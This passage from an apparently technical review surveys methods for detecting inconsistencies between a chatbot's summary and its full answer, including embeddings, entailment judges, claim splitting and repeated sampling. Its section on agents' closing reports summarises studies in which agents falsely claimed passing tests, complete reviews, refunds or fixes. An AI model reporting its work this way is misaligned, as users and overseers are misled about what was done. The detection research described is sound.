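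Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) controlled the changes more tightly in *Sentence Smith*. Their program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one element of the graph, and generates a new sentence from it. For example, it can turn "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". The program kept a result only if an entailment model classified it as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence. Two people checked 200 of the results and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

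The team compared each altered sentence with a true paraphrase, using 29 embedding models and about 13,000 examples. The table shows how often the altered sentence scored at least as close to the original as the paraphrase did.

| Change | Altered sentence at least as close |
|---|---|
| Word replaced with its opposite | 31% |
| Negation | 29% |
| Roles swapped | 21% |
| Detail removed | 10% |
| Word replaced with a more general one | 9% |

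Word overlap affected scores here too. The best model scored 0.95 out of 1 when the paraphrases kept most of the original words, but 0.80 when they were looser. Most other models' scores fell by more.

Both of these tests ask which of two sentences is closer to a third, so they too are easier than judging a single summary.

### False alarms when most errors must be caught

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Debu Sinha asked how many good answers a check would flag if it had to catch about 95% of the bad ones. The comparison is between an answer and the source text behind it. Three scores go into the check, and a higher value is more suspect in each:

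- embedding distance = 1 − maxᵢ cos(r, cᵢ), where r is the answer and the cᵢ are the sentences of the source
- entailment score = 1 − P(the source entails the answer)
- word score = the share of content words in the answer that overlap little with the source

The combined score S is their plain average. Sinha then set the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that derives it from known examples:

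1. Collect n answers that are known to be hallucinations, and score them.
2. Choose the share of hallucinations that the check may miss, α. Here it is 0.05.
3. Place the threshold so that a share of about 1 − α of the known hallucinations falls on the suspect side.
4. Flag every new answer that falls on that side.

Sinha states the rule for scores where low values are suspect, such as the entailment probability. The threshold is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting up from the lowest. For one calibration set, which has 629 hallucinations, this is the 599th lowest score. For S, where high values are suspect, the same position is counted down from the highest score.

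If new hallucinations come from the same source as the known ones, this procedure catches at least 95% of them on average. It promises nothing about false alarms, which have to be measured on good answers. With the target at 95%, Sinha found:

| Test set | Where the bad answers come from | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Correct answers to other questions, swapped in | 0% |
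| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 50% |

The swapped answers come from different documents, so catching them only requires noticing a change of subject. The 0% therefore says little about contradictions.

The scores carried some information despite the false alarm rate of 100%. On HaluEval, the embedding distance alone had an AUROC of 0.72, and the entailment score had 0.81. The average entailment probability was 0.93 for good answers and 0.41 for hallucinations, but a few hallucinations scored almost 1. To catch 95% of all hallucinations, the check had to flag every answer that scored below about 0.999, which included nearly all the good ones.

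A lower detection target would cause fewer false alarms. Sinha concludes that the false alarm rate on real hallucinations stays above 90% at every operating point, but the 88% and 50% in the table contradict this. The paper also tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge, asking it to label each answer as faithful or a hallucination. On 200 HaluEval examples, it had a false alarm rate of 7% but caught only 67% of the hallucinations, and because it gave one-word verdicts, there was no threshold to adjust. Sinha estimates that the embedding method would have had a false alarm rate of 78% at the same detection rate. The judge's 7% should therefore be compared with 78% rather than 100%, which is still a very large difference.

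The WikiBio result is harder to interpret. Sinha claims that scores on this set run in the reverse direction, but the paper's averages don't fit that claim. Hallucinations average higher than good answers on both WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066) and HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302). Also, 92% of the WikiBio answers are hallucinations, so the 50% figure probably rests on few good answers.

### Where HaluEval's errors came from

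Most of HaluEval is synthetic, although Sinha treats it as a set of real hallucinations, in contrast to the synthetic swapped answers. *HaluEval* (2023) describes a sampling-then-filtering procedure in which ChatGPT is instructed to write hallucinated answers and a filter selects the difficult ones. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes the same two steps and lists the tasks as question answering, dialogue and summarization. People did annotate genuine ChatGPT replies for another part of the benchmark, but those replies were to ordinary user queries.

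Sinha's method needs a source text for every answer, so it presumably used the generated part. According to *CHORD* (2026), a paper on a newer detection method, a question-answering item contains a passage, a question, a right answer and a hallucinated one.

The 0% and the 100% therefore compare two kinds of artificial error, one far from the right answer and one that a filter selected for being hard to spot. The filter may make HaluEval harder than ordinary use. But Marín argues that text written under an instruction to be false carries traces of that instruction, and a detector might pick up those traces instead of the falsehood. *HaluEval* warns that the quality of its examples depends on how well ChatGPT followed a complex instruction.

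RAGTruth is better evidence about everyday errors, because its models were simply trying to answer. The check's false alarm rate on RAGTruth was 88%, based on only 65 good answers (95% confidence interval 77–95%). Even a rate of 77% would make the check unusable at this detection rate. However, this test compared answers with source documents, not summaries with full answers.

### Similarity to a reference answer

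Some researchers have compared answers with a reference answer instead of a source. The largest such comparison is *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026), which introduces a score called NameRank for how widely models can state facts about a person or product. Li and Shi asked 36 models about 4,685 names and used a language model to judge whether each response gave a specific, accurate detail that was not in the question.

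Embedding similarity to the reference text averaged 0.88 for the 84,518 responses that passed and 0.80 for the 43,831 that failed, not counting those that declined to answer. The two groups overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. The most misleading cases were confident, invented biographies of little-known researchers with common names. An invented biography of a computer scientist still discusses computer science, so it resembles the real one. Some responses failed because they were vague rather than false, so false statements don't explain all of the overlap.

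The below-chance AUROC of 0.41 for embedding similarity in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* also comes from a comparison with reference answers. LLaMA-2-7B, an older open model, wrote the answers being checked, and another model judged which ones were hallucinations. Plain word overlap did about as badly, at 0.42.

That result may have less to do with contradictions than it seems. The questions came from SQuAD v2, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. The right response to those is to decline, and there is no reference answer to compare it with. If correct refusals received low similarity scores, that alone could push the AUROC below 0.5. The paper doesn't report separate results for answerable and unanswerable questions.

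### Embeddings that respond to negation

One response is to train better embeddings. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to write four negated versions and two hedged versions (with words such as "probably") of each of about 31,000 sentences. They then trained an existing embedding model, MPNet, to move the hedged versions closer to the original sentence and the negated ones further away.

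The training worked well on the paper's own example. Before training, "Global warming is real" had a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real". After training, its similarity to the contradicting sentence fell to 0.39, and its similarity to the agreeing one rose to 0.85.

Training raised the model's average score on four negation benchmarks from 32 to 54. One of these benchmarks tests whether the model ranks two documents correctly for both of two contrasting queries. It did so in 8% of cases before training and 41% after, where chance is 25%. The average over 56 general datasets fell only slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1, but retrieval fell from 43.1 to 35.8. A developer who also uses embeddings to find relevant passages might want a separate model for that.

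Training the model on hedged sentences, so that it treats "I will probably go" as close to "I will go", may make it harder to notice when a summary drops a "probably" that matters. In the drift guard audit, weakening "must" to "should" was already among the edits with the worst scores.

Cao avoids retraining and changes how much each number in the embedding counts. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each position in the embedding. Given a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation, one can therefore work out how much each position k favors the paraphrase. Averaged over many examples, this gives a value v̄ₖ, which Cao scales so that the largest is 1. The weights are then:

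wₖ = exp(a · v̄ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(a · v̄ᵢ)

A larger value of a puts more weight on the positions that help tell negations from paraphrases. The developer can apply the weights when checking for contradictions and use the unweighted embeddings for everything else.

With these weights, eight recent embedding models picked the paraphrase over the negation 82% of the time, up from 77%. A harder test offers three choices and combines negation with opposites, so a model has to place "not happy" close to "sad". Learning the weights from 1,000 examples of this harder kind raised accuracy from 59% to 75%, and 200 examples worked nearly as well. But weights learned from simple negation raised accuracy on the harder test by only about 2 points. Like the repairs Frias tried, this one seems to depend heavily on examples that resemble the texts it is used on.

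These results show that embeddings can reflect negation much better than they usually do. Neither study tested changed numbers separately or compared summaries with full answers.

### Comparing angles with the question and the source

Another reply is to use the customer's question as a second point of comparison. Marin (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, proposes that answers which ignore their source tend to stay close to the question. For a response r, a question q and a source text c, the index is:

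SGI = θ(r, q) / θ(r, c)

Here θ is the angle between two embeddings, the arccosine of their cosine similarity. A ratio above 1 means that the response is closer to the source than to the question. On 5,000 HaluEval items, the ratio averaged 1.19 for correct answers and 0.91 for hallucinated ones. AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.82 across five embedding models.

The index works less well when the question and the source are similar to each other, because the two angles can then differ only a little and the ratio stays near 1. AUROC was 0.72 for the third of items where question and source were closest, and 0.83 where they were furthest apart. It was also lower for the shortest responses (0.77) than for the longest (0.89). Both patterns make the index less suited to checking summaries, because summaries are short and the full answer, which would take the place of the source, usually stays on the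 subject of the question.

In Marin's results, comparing an answer with its source also seems to add little. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, in standard deviations. Between correct and hallucinated answers, it was 1.39–1.62 for the angle to the question, 0.38–0.45 for the angle to the source, and 0.92–1.28 for the full index. The angle to the question therefore separated the groups better by itself than the full index did. A check that compares only a summary with its full answer relies on the angle to the source, the weaker of the two. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's wrong answers on instruction, so their closeness to the question might result from how it wrote them.

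On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, AUROC fell to 0.478. The angles don't separate "The Sun's distance causes the seasons" from "the Earth's tilt causes the seasons", which is on the same topic. Marin concludes that the index measures whether a response engages with the source's topic, not whether it is accurate.

Marín's 2026 paper tries to predict which errors this kind of geometry can detect, using 212 false answers that a non-expert wrote from memory. A person asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works might describe the correction of misfolded proteins, which brings in vocabulary from another field and moves the embedding away from that of a correct answer. If asked about the rules for a Roth IRA, an American retirement account, the person might invent a flat 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts at 65. Those terms all belong to retirement finance, so the embedding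 stays close to that of a correct answer.

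## Checking the summary claim by claim with entailment models and language model judges

A program can check whether the full answer supports each claim in the summary, instead of measuring how similar the two texts are.

### The steps

1. **Split.** The program breaks the summary into claims that can each be true or false, usually by prompting a language model.
2. **Find.** For each claim, it picks out the relevant passage of the full answer. If the full answer is short, it can use all of it.
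3. **Label.** An entailment model or a language model judge labels the claim as supported by the passage, contradicted by it, or absent from it.
4. **Combine.** The program turns the labels into one verdict on the summary.

In case A, the summary makes two claims: the shop refunds opened items, and the customer has 14 days. The full answer supports the time limit but contradicts the refund on opened items, so the summary fails. A reviewer can see which claim failed and which sentence in the full answer it conflicts with. In case B, the summary claims that the shop refunds unopened items and that the limit is 30 days. The full answer supports both claims, so the summary passes, even though the real limit is 14 days.

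If a summary also promised free return postage, that claim would be absent from the full answer. Absent claims are worth flagging too, because a summary shouldn't add anything. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) counts any claim without support in the source as hallucinated, even if another source would support it. But a program should label absent and contradicted claims separately, because when a claim is only absent, both texts may be correct.

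### From sentence pairs to judges

FactCC (2020) trained an early classifier for this task on examples made by swapping names in correct sentences or inserting negations. SummaC (2022) paired each document sentence with each summary sentence and scored the pairs for entailment. AlignScore (2023) used much more training data so that one model would work across tasks. MiniCheck (2024) used synthetic examples to train a small model that matched GPT-4.

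In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that these models hold the top five published places on the main public leaderboard for this task.

### Multiplying the claims' probabilities

Factored Verification asks a model how likely it is that the source supports each claim, and multiplies the results:

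P(summary) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

It flags the summary if the product of the claim scores is below a threshold. (The paper has "greater than", which appears to be a slip.) A single low-scoring claim lowers the product sharply. For example, nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.10 have a product of 0.06 but a mean of 0.87.

Several slightly doubtful claims can also make the product low. Ten claims at 0.95 each give about 0.60, and twenty give about 0.36. With a threshold of 0.50, a summary fails once it has 14 such claims. If the probabilities are accurate, a longer summary deserves less trust as a whole because it has more chances to contain an error. But the product is a poor way to compare models because it favors those whose summaries make fewer claims. Taking the lowest claim probability instead would give 0.95 for both the ten-claim and twenty-claim summaries, and 0.10 for the one with the bad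 claim.

Multiplying is only correct if the claims are independent, which George and Stuhlmüller assume for simplicity. Claims in one summary often aren't. A model that confuses two shops' policies will probably get both the time limit and the conditions wrong. Without the assumption, ten claims at 0.95 only give a range for the probability that all ten are right:

- It is at most 0.95, if the claims are all right or all wrong together.
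- It is at least 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50, if no two claims are ever wrong together.

Errors with a common cause push the probability toward the top of this range, so 0.60 is probably too low. Splitting can add to this underestimate by putting the same fact into two claims, which counts any doubt about it twice.

George and Stuhlmüller tested the method on 4,000 HaluEval summarization items. With ChatGPT as the judge, accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 63.3% when ChatGPT listed and verified all the claims in response to a single prompt. With GPT-4, accuracy was 76.2%, only slightly higher than the 75.5% it reached by reasoning step by step about the whole summary. The researchers also read about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts on summaries of scientific papers and agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones.

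### What counts as a contradiction

A judge needs a strict definition of contradiction. *Beyond Correctness*, for example, requires that both claims concern the same object under the same conditions and that neither has been withdrawn. Suppose a full answer first gives a limit of 30 days, then corrects it to 14, and the summary gives 14. A checker that retrieves only the sentence giving 30 days will report a contradiction, although the full answer no longer asserts that limit. If the full answer is short enough, the judge should see all of it.

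Even with a clear definition, judges identify contradictions less reliably than faults of form. *Beyond Correctness* compared several judges with human labels on 2,500 responses to questions about images. When the Hy3 model flagged a contradiction, it was right 48.8% of the time, and it caught 69.8% of the real ones. When it flagged stray reasoning left in the answer, it was right 98.7% of the time, and it caught 83.0% of the real cases. Hy3 wasn't given the images, and earlier judges had disagreed on about three in ten of the responses, so ordinary text should be easier. But this is one of the few tests of contradictions within a single response, where a closing summary often appears.

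### What splitting loses

Splitting a summary into claims can separate a fact from its condition. Suppose that, according to the full answer, a shop gives refunds within 14 days and exchanges within 30, but the summary gives 30 days as the limit for refunds. If the program splits the summary into "the shop gives refunds" and "the limit is 30 days", the full answer supports both claims, and the false summary passes. Each claim therefore has to include what it applies to and any conditions, as in "the limit for refunds is 30 days".

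Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested claim splitting in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. They collected about 1,400 pairs of source texts and summaries, listed every inconsistency in each summary, and tested whether four large models from 2024 could find the same errors. In one method, the model reasoned about the whole summary at once, and in another it split the summary into claims and checked each one.

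The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. It averaged 0.60 for the whole-summary method and 0.55 for splitting. Most of that gap came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell from 0.57 to 0.42. Splitting changed the other three models' scores by 0.05 or less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result without outside help, at 0.67. It found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real.

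The models often flagged details that the summary had left out, although the prompt limited the check to what the summary contained. They also missed many additions that were true but not in the source. For example, a summary might add the name Ryugu when the source mentions only a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid. When annotators replaced such additions with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false ones. It seems to have accepted the true versions because it had learned those facts in training. This is less likely with a shop's refund policy, which a judge probably hasn't memorized.

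Like similarity checks, claim checking isn't designed to find omissions. A strict judge might still reject "You can get a refund within 14 days" because the full answer limits refunds to unopened items, but a lenient judge would accept it.

### How well current checkers do

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks models by how well they judge whether a document supports a claim. The test has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, and each system is scored by its average balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 50%. In November 2026, the best published single model scored 79.5%. Top systems reach about 91% on the easiest dataset and 60% on the hardest.

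Hobbs and Hinson, whose company develops the checker GauntletScore, also scored 79.5% with a system that combines three models. The system splits each claim into parts and counts a contradiction only if two models agree. Two of the three are fast decision models. Used alone, each accepted about 89% of the supported claims but caught only about 67% of the unsupported ones. A developer who uses just one of these fast models can expect it to miss about a third of the unsupported claims in similar material.

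The dataset most like a summary check has multi-sentence summaries of full news articles. The six single models with the highest averages scored 64–68% on it, while GauntletScore reached 76%. This is some evidence that splitting summaries into claims helps, but GauntletScore also uses several models, which may explain the difference instead.

### Long texts

*LongNovel* (2026) tests judges on summaries of Chinese and English fiction. The source passages range from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and half of the 600 test summaries contain hallucinations. These are some of the balanced accuracies:

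| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.568 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.500 | 0.420 | 0.310 |

MiniCheck-7B, a specialized model built for shorter texts, did no better than chance at any text length. Some of the lowest scores come from models that failed to give a usable verdict, which the benchmark counted as an error. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did about as well as the commercial models after training on the benchmark's training set, but a developer's texts may contain different kinds of errors from those in that set. The two longest settings have only 100 summaries each, so differences of a few points mean little.

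The benchmark also tested a method that cuts the summary into pieces of 75 characters and compares each with a matching passage. An English summary of 1,200 words makes roughly 100 pieces, and it passes only if every piece does. At 64,000 tokens, this method lowered DeepSeek-v3's score from 0.68 to about chance but raised GPT-5.2-chat's slightly, from 0.81 to 0.83. *LongNovel* attributes the difference to errors that accumulate when a weaker judge makes many decisions, much as false alarms accumulate when a similarity check uses the minimum score.

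A chatbot's full answer is usually far shorter than these passages, so the program can often give the judge the whole answer and skip the search step.

### Thresholds that shift between datasets

Many entailment checkers output a score, so a developer has to choose a threshold for flagging errors. Chandler, Surve and Su (2024), in *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, tested five checkers, including SummaC and AlignScore, and found that the best threshold varied widely between datasets. Earlier studies had usually tuned the threshold on part of the dataset they were testing. When Chandler and colleagues instead tuned it on other datasets, or set it at the midpoint of the score's range, accuracy fell substantially.

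A judge that answers yes or no has no visible threshold, but its strictness can vary too. Chandler and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, with the same kind of prompt, missed 69% of the faulty summaries in one set of dialogues and 46% in another. Performance can also drop for reasons other than the threshold, as it did for Frias's entailment model on a second set of edits. Published accuracy is therefore a weak guide to how well a checker will work on a developer's own texts.

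### Agents' closing reports

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself, then sends the user a short report. Checking this report against the record of the work is similar to checking a summary against a full answer, because the same system did the work and wrote the report. The record is a better reference than a full answer because software logs the agent's actions as they happen.

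In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 coding agent reports from real sessions with developers and compared the claims in each with the earlier conversation and logs. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records showed. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Others were simple slips, such as giving 14 as the number of items on a to-do list that had ten.

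The team then used GPT-6 Astra to detect these unfaithful claims in two ways. Simply asking the model to find them caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The team's own detector, which checks each claim against the record and looks for the kinds of error the team had seen before, caught 87%. Of the claims it flagged, 91% were unfaithful, and it wrongly flagged about 2% of faithful claims. This is the strongest recent result for checking claim by claim, but the list of likely errors may explain part of the gain, and the team labeled the test reports itself, which might favor its detector.

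A weaker judge did much worse on sessions from the same collection. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. In a sample of 99 claims, the model judged 67% to be supported by the log, while a person reading the same logs judged only 36% to be supported. The model rejected 26 of the 63 claims the person rejected. For one rejected claim, "All tests pass", the log showed searches through test files but no test runs.

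Confident wording may partly explain why judges are too lenient. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer service agents that reported success when the database showed the task had failed. In one case, an airline agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. Five judges read the full transcripts, and none reached an AUROC above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even when given a description of the correct outcome. They were more likely to judge a task complete when the agent used phrases such as "successfully updated". A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

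Ordinary code can make the judge's task easier by checking the record first. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files. A program checked which files each agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. A judge then received the list of unopened files and the agent's report, without the long transcript.

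In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27% it didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

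Even a report without false claims can leave out a lot. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, wrote 4,799 questions about what happened during 37 coding tasks. A language model answered 93% correctly from the full record but only 52% from the agent's reports. Human annotators estimated that more than half of the missing information concerned things the reports mentioned without enough detail. For example, one report mentioned a test but didn't identify the two test scripts or explain what each did. A developer could check a chatbot's summary the same way, by writing questions from the full answer and testing whether the summary answers them. The questions would have to focus on conditions that matter to the customer, since a summary is supposed to leave out detail.

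Reports of success seem to need the most checking. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine reports of completion but none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

A report can also match the agent's record and still be false. In a stress test in *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair a database while a hidden process restored the fault about once per second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. Each time, the agent had run a test that passed before the fault returned, so its log supported the false report.

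## When the summary and the full answer share the same error

In case B, the summary repeats the full answer's false limit of 30 days. Any check that uses the full answer as its reference should pass this summary, and a more accurate check will pass it more reliably.

Passing the consistency check is only weak evidence that an answer is true when the model wrote the summary from the full answer. Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's full answers are true, and that its summaries agree with 98% of the true ones and 97% of the false ones. A pass then raises the chance that an answer is true from 80% to 80.2%.

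A second answer is better evidence if the model produces it without the first one in its prompt. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3 each question twice, the second time supplying the opening words of the answer, such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Between 83% and 90% of the true answers stayed the same, depending on the opening and the set of questions, but so did 33–48% of the false ones. Confident and doubtful openings worked about equally well.

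On one set of questions, 34.5% of the first answers were true. With "It must be", 82.8% of the true answers and 32.9% of the false ones stayed the same. Among the answers that stayed the same, the share that were true is:

(0.345 × 0.828) / (0.345 × 0.828 + 0.655 × 0.329) ≈ 0.57

A match raised the chance that an answer was true from about a third to over half, but 43% of the matching answers were still false. GPT-3 is obsolete, and its numbers won't carry over to current models. A developer can still use the same calculation for a current model if they can measure the three inputs on their own questions.

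### The idea behind repeated sampling

Many detection methods assume that agreement indicates truth. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), an influential early example, is based on the idea that a model's repeated answers should agree on a fact it has learned and diverge on one it hasn't. In the paper's example, a model completing "Lionel Messi is a" will give "footballer" a high probability because Messi appears often in training data. For "John Smith is a", many continuations are about equally likely, so repeated samples will differ.

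SelfCheckGPT first takes the model's main response, generated with randomness turned off. It then samples 20 more responses to the same request with randomness on, and compares each sentence of the main response with every sample. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to compare them, including BERTScore, word counts and an entailment model. The best was to ask a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average:

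score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) / 20

Suppose the chatbot's main response falsely says that the limit is 30 days, and 18 of the 20 samples support that. The sentence scores 0.10. A true sentence that only 12 samples support scores 0.40, so it looks four times as suspect.

The SelfCheckGPT test used the same 238 biographies as CheckEmbed's, and 73% of their 1,908 sentences were at least partly false. Scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect method gets 1 and a random one gets the share of items it is meant to find. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.93 at finding false sentences (chance was 0.73) and 0.67 at finding true ones (chance was 0.27), which is good for a method with no outside source. But much of what GPT-3 wrote in these biographies was probably guesswork, and guesswork produces the kind of error the method can catch.

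Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, rests on a similar assumption but scores the whole set of answers. After sorting ten sampled answers into groups with the same meaning, the program computes:

SE = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

P(Cᵢ) is the probability of group i. The program can calculate it from the probabilities of the words in each answer, or use the group's share of the ten answers. If eight answers say 14 days and two say 30, the entropy is 0.50 using natural logarithms. If all ten say 30, the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value.

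A long text makes many claims, and two samples may differ only because they cover different ones. So for biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split the text into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answered every question three times. For each question, they computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim, then averaged it across the questions. A developer could do the same with the claims in a summary.

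Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy only for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

### Errors that don't vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats every time. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original. For each of four models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and two question collections, they built two test sets with the same number of wrong answers. The errors were self-consistent in one set and varied in the other. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and question collections.

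| Method | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The sharp drop for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. If every sample means the same thing, the entropy is at or near 0, and no true answer can score lower. Some true answers vary, so the method will tend to rank them as more suspect than the errors. The other rows are more informative because those methods don't compare samples, yet they also did worse on self-consistent errors. Even inside the model, these errors seem to look more like correct answers than other errors do.

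Tan and colleagues counted errors that varied across repeated samples and self-consistent errors, in which a model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, in nine models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. On a set of science questions, the varying errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated sampling would therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

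Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the prompt instead of resampling. One test question was about antibiotics for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When they shuffled the answer options, Llama3-8B picked different drugs. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, always picked tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A check for varying answers would flag the first model and pass the second, whose error people are more likely to believe.

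The mix of errors also differs by subject. Models answered about 25–30% of questions correctly on both Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, and TruthfulQA. Their errors were mostly persistent on TruthfulQA but mostly random on Med-HALT, where more than half of the answers changed with the prompt although overall accuracy barely moved. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing detectors "detect consistency, not correctness". A detector could therefore look much better when tested on questions like Med-HALT's than on common misconceptions like TruthfulQA's.

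### Short and long answers to the same question

The SLAQ benchmark of Obaid ul Islam and colleagues comes closer to comparing a summary with a full answer. They asked 16 models, of 1 to 12 billion parameters, about each of 3,000 facts from Wikipedia twice, once by itself and once as one of five related facts in a longer question. The models answered each question separately, and a language model judge marked every answer right or wrong.

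SLAQ calls a fact aligned if both answers are right or both are wrong. Nearly every model was aligned on 73–78% of facts, whatever its size. To separate the two cases, the benchmark also computes a signed alignment, which counts +1 if both answers are right, −1 if both are wrong and 0 if only one is right. The average was negative for all 16 models, from −0.01 to −0.51, so every model got both answers wrong more often than it got both right.

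The two scores together give the share of facts in each group:

both right = (alignment + signed alignment) / 2

both wrong = (alignment − signed alignment) / 2

If a model has an alignment of 0.75 and a signed alignment of −0.25, both answers are right for 25% of facts and both are wrong for 50%, so they are right for only a third of the aligned facts. At the same alignment, they would be right for 49% of the aligned facts if the signed alignment were −0.01, and for 16% if it were −0.51.

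SLAQ also counts two different wrong answers as aligned, so these figures are not the chances that two answers with the same meaning are true. In one example, the correct dates are 264 to 241 BCE, but the short answer was "264 to 243 BCE" and the long one was "264 to 241 AD". SLAQ counts the fact as aligned because both answers are wrong, but a consistency check should flag the pair.

To get the chance of truth after a real match, one also needs the share of both-wrong pairs that give the same wrong answer. Call it s. In the illustration, the chance is:

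0.25 / (0.25 + 0.50 × s)

This is 33% if all the wrong pairs match, 50% if half do, and 71% if a fifth do. SLAQ doesn't measure what share of wrong pairs match. Half of its topics are among Wikipedia's least-viewed pages, and all the models it tests are small, so a large model answering common questions should do much better.

When only one of the two answers was right, it was usually the short one. In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. A developer who can check only part of a long answer might therefore start with the facts near the end. Errors also came in runs, and after three wrong facts in a row, the next was right only 24% of the time. This may be partly because a model that has learned little about an obscure subject will probably miss several facts about it.

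### Reasoning models and more recent tests

Reasoning makes models more accurate, but it may also make their errors harder to detect by repetition. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing anything else. Each model answered every problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

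C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If a model gives six wrong answers, four of them "30 days" and two "60 days", C is (12 + 2) / 30 ≈ 0.47.

C was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, across five problem sets and both model sizes. For the larger model on one set of math problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. C also rose on problems that the model often got wrong in both modes, so the increase doesn't come only from reasoning leaving just the hardest problems unsolved.

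Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. For majority voting, the two effects roughly cancelled out on the main set of math problems. For someone checking a single answer, reasoning makes an error less likely, but an error that does occur is more likely to recur on a second attempt.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how often a model is wrong when its repeated answers strongly agree. The data came from 53 students, who had models from the GPT-4.1 family answer each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was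 wrong in 36% of those.

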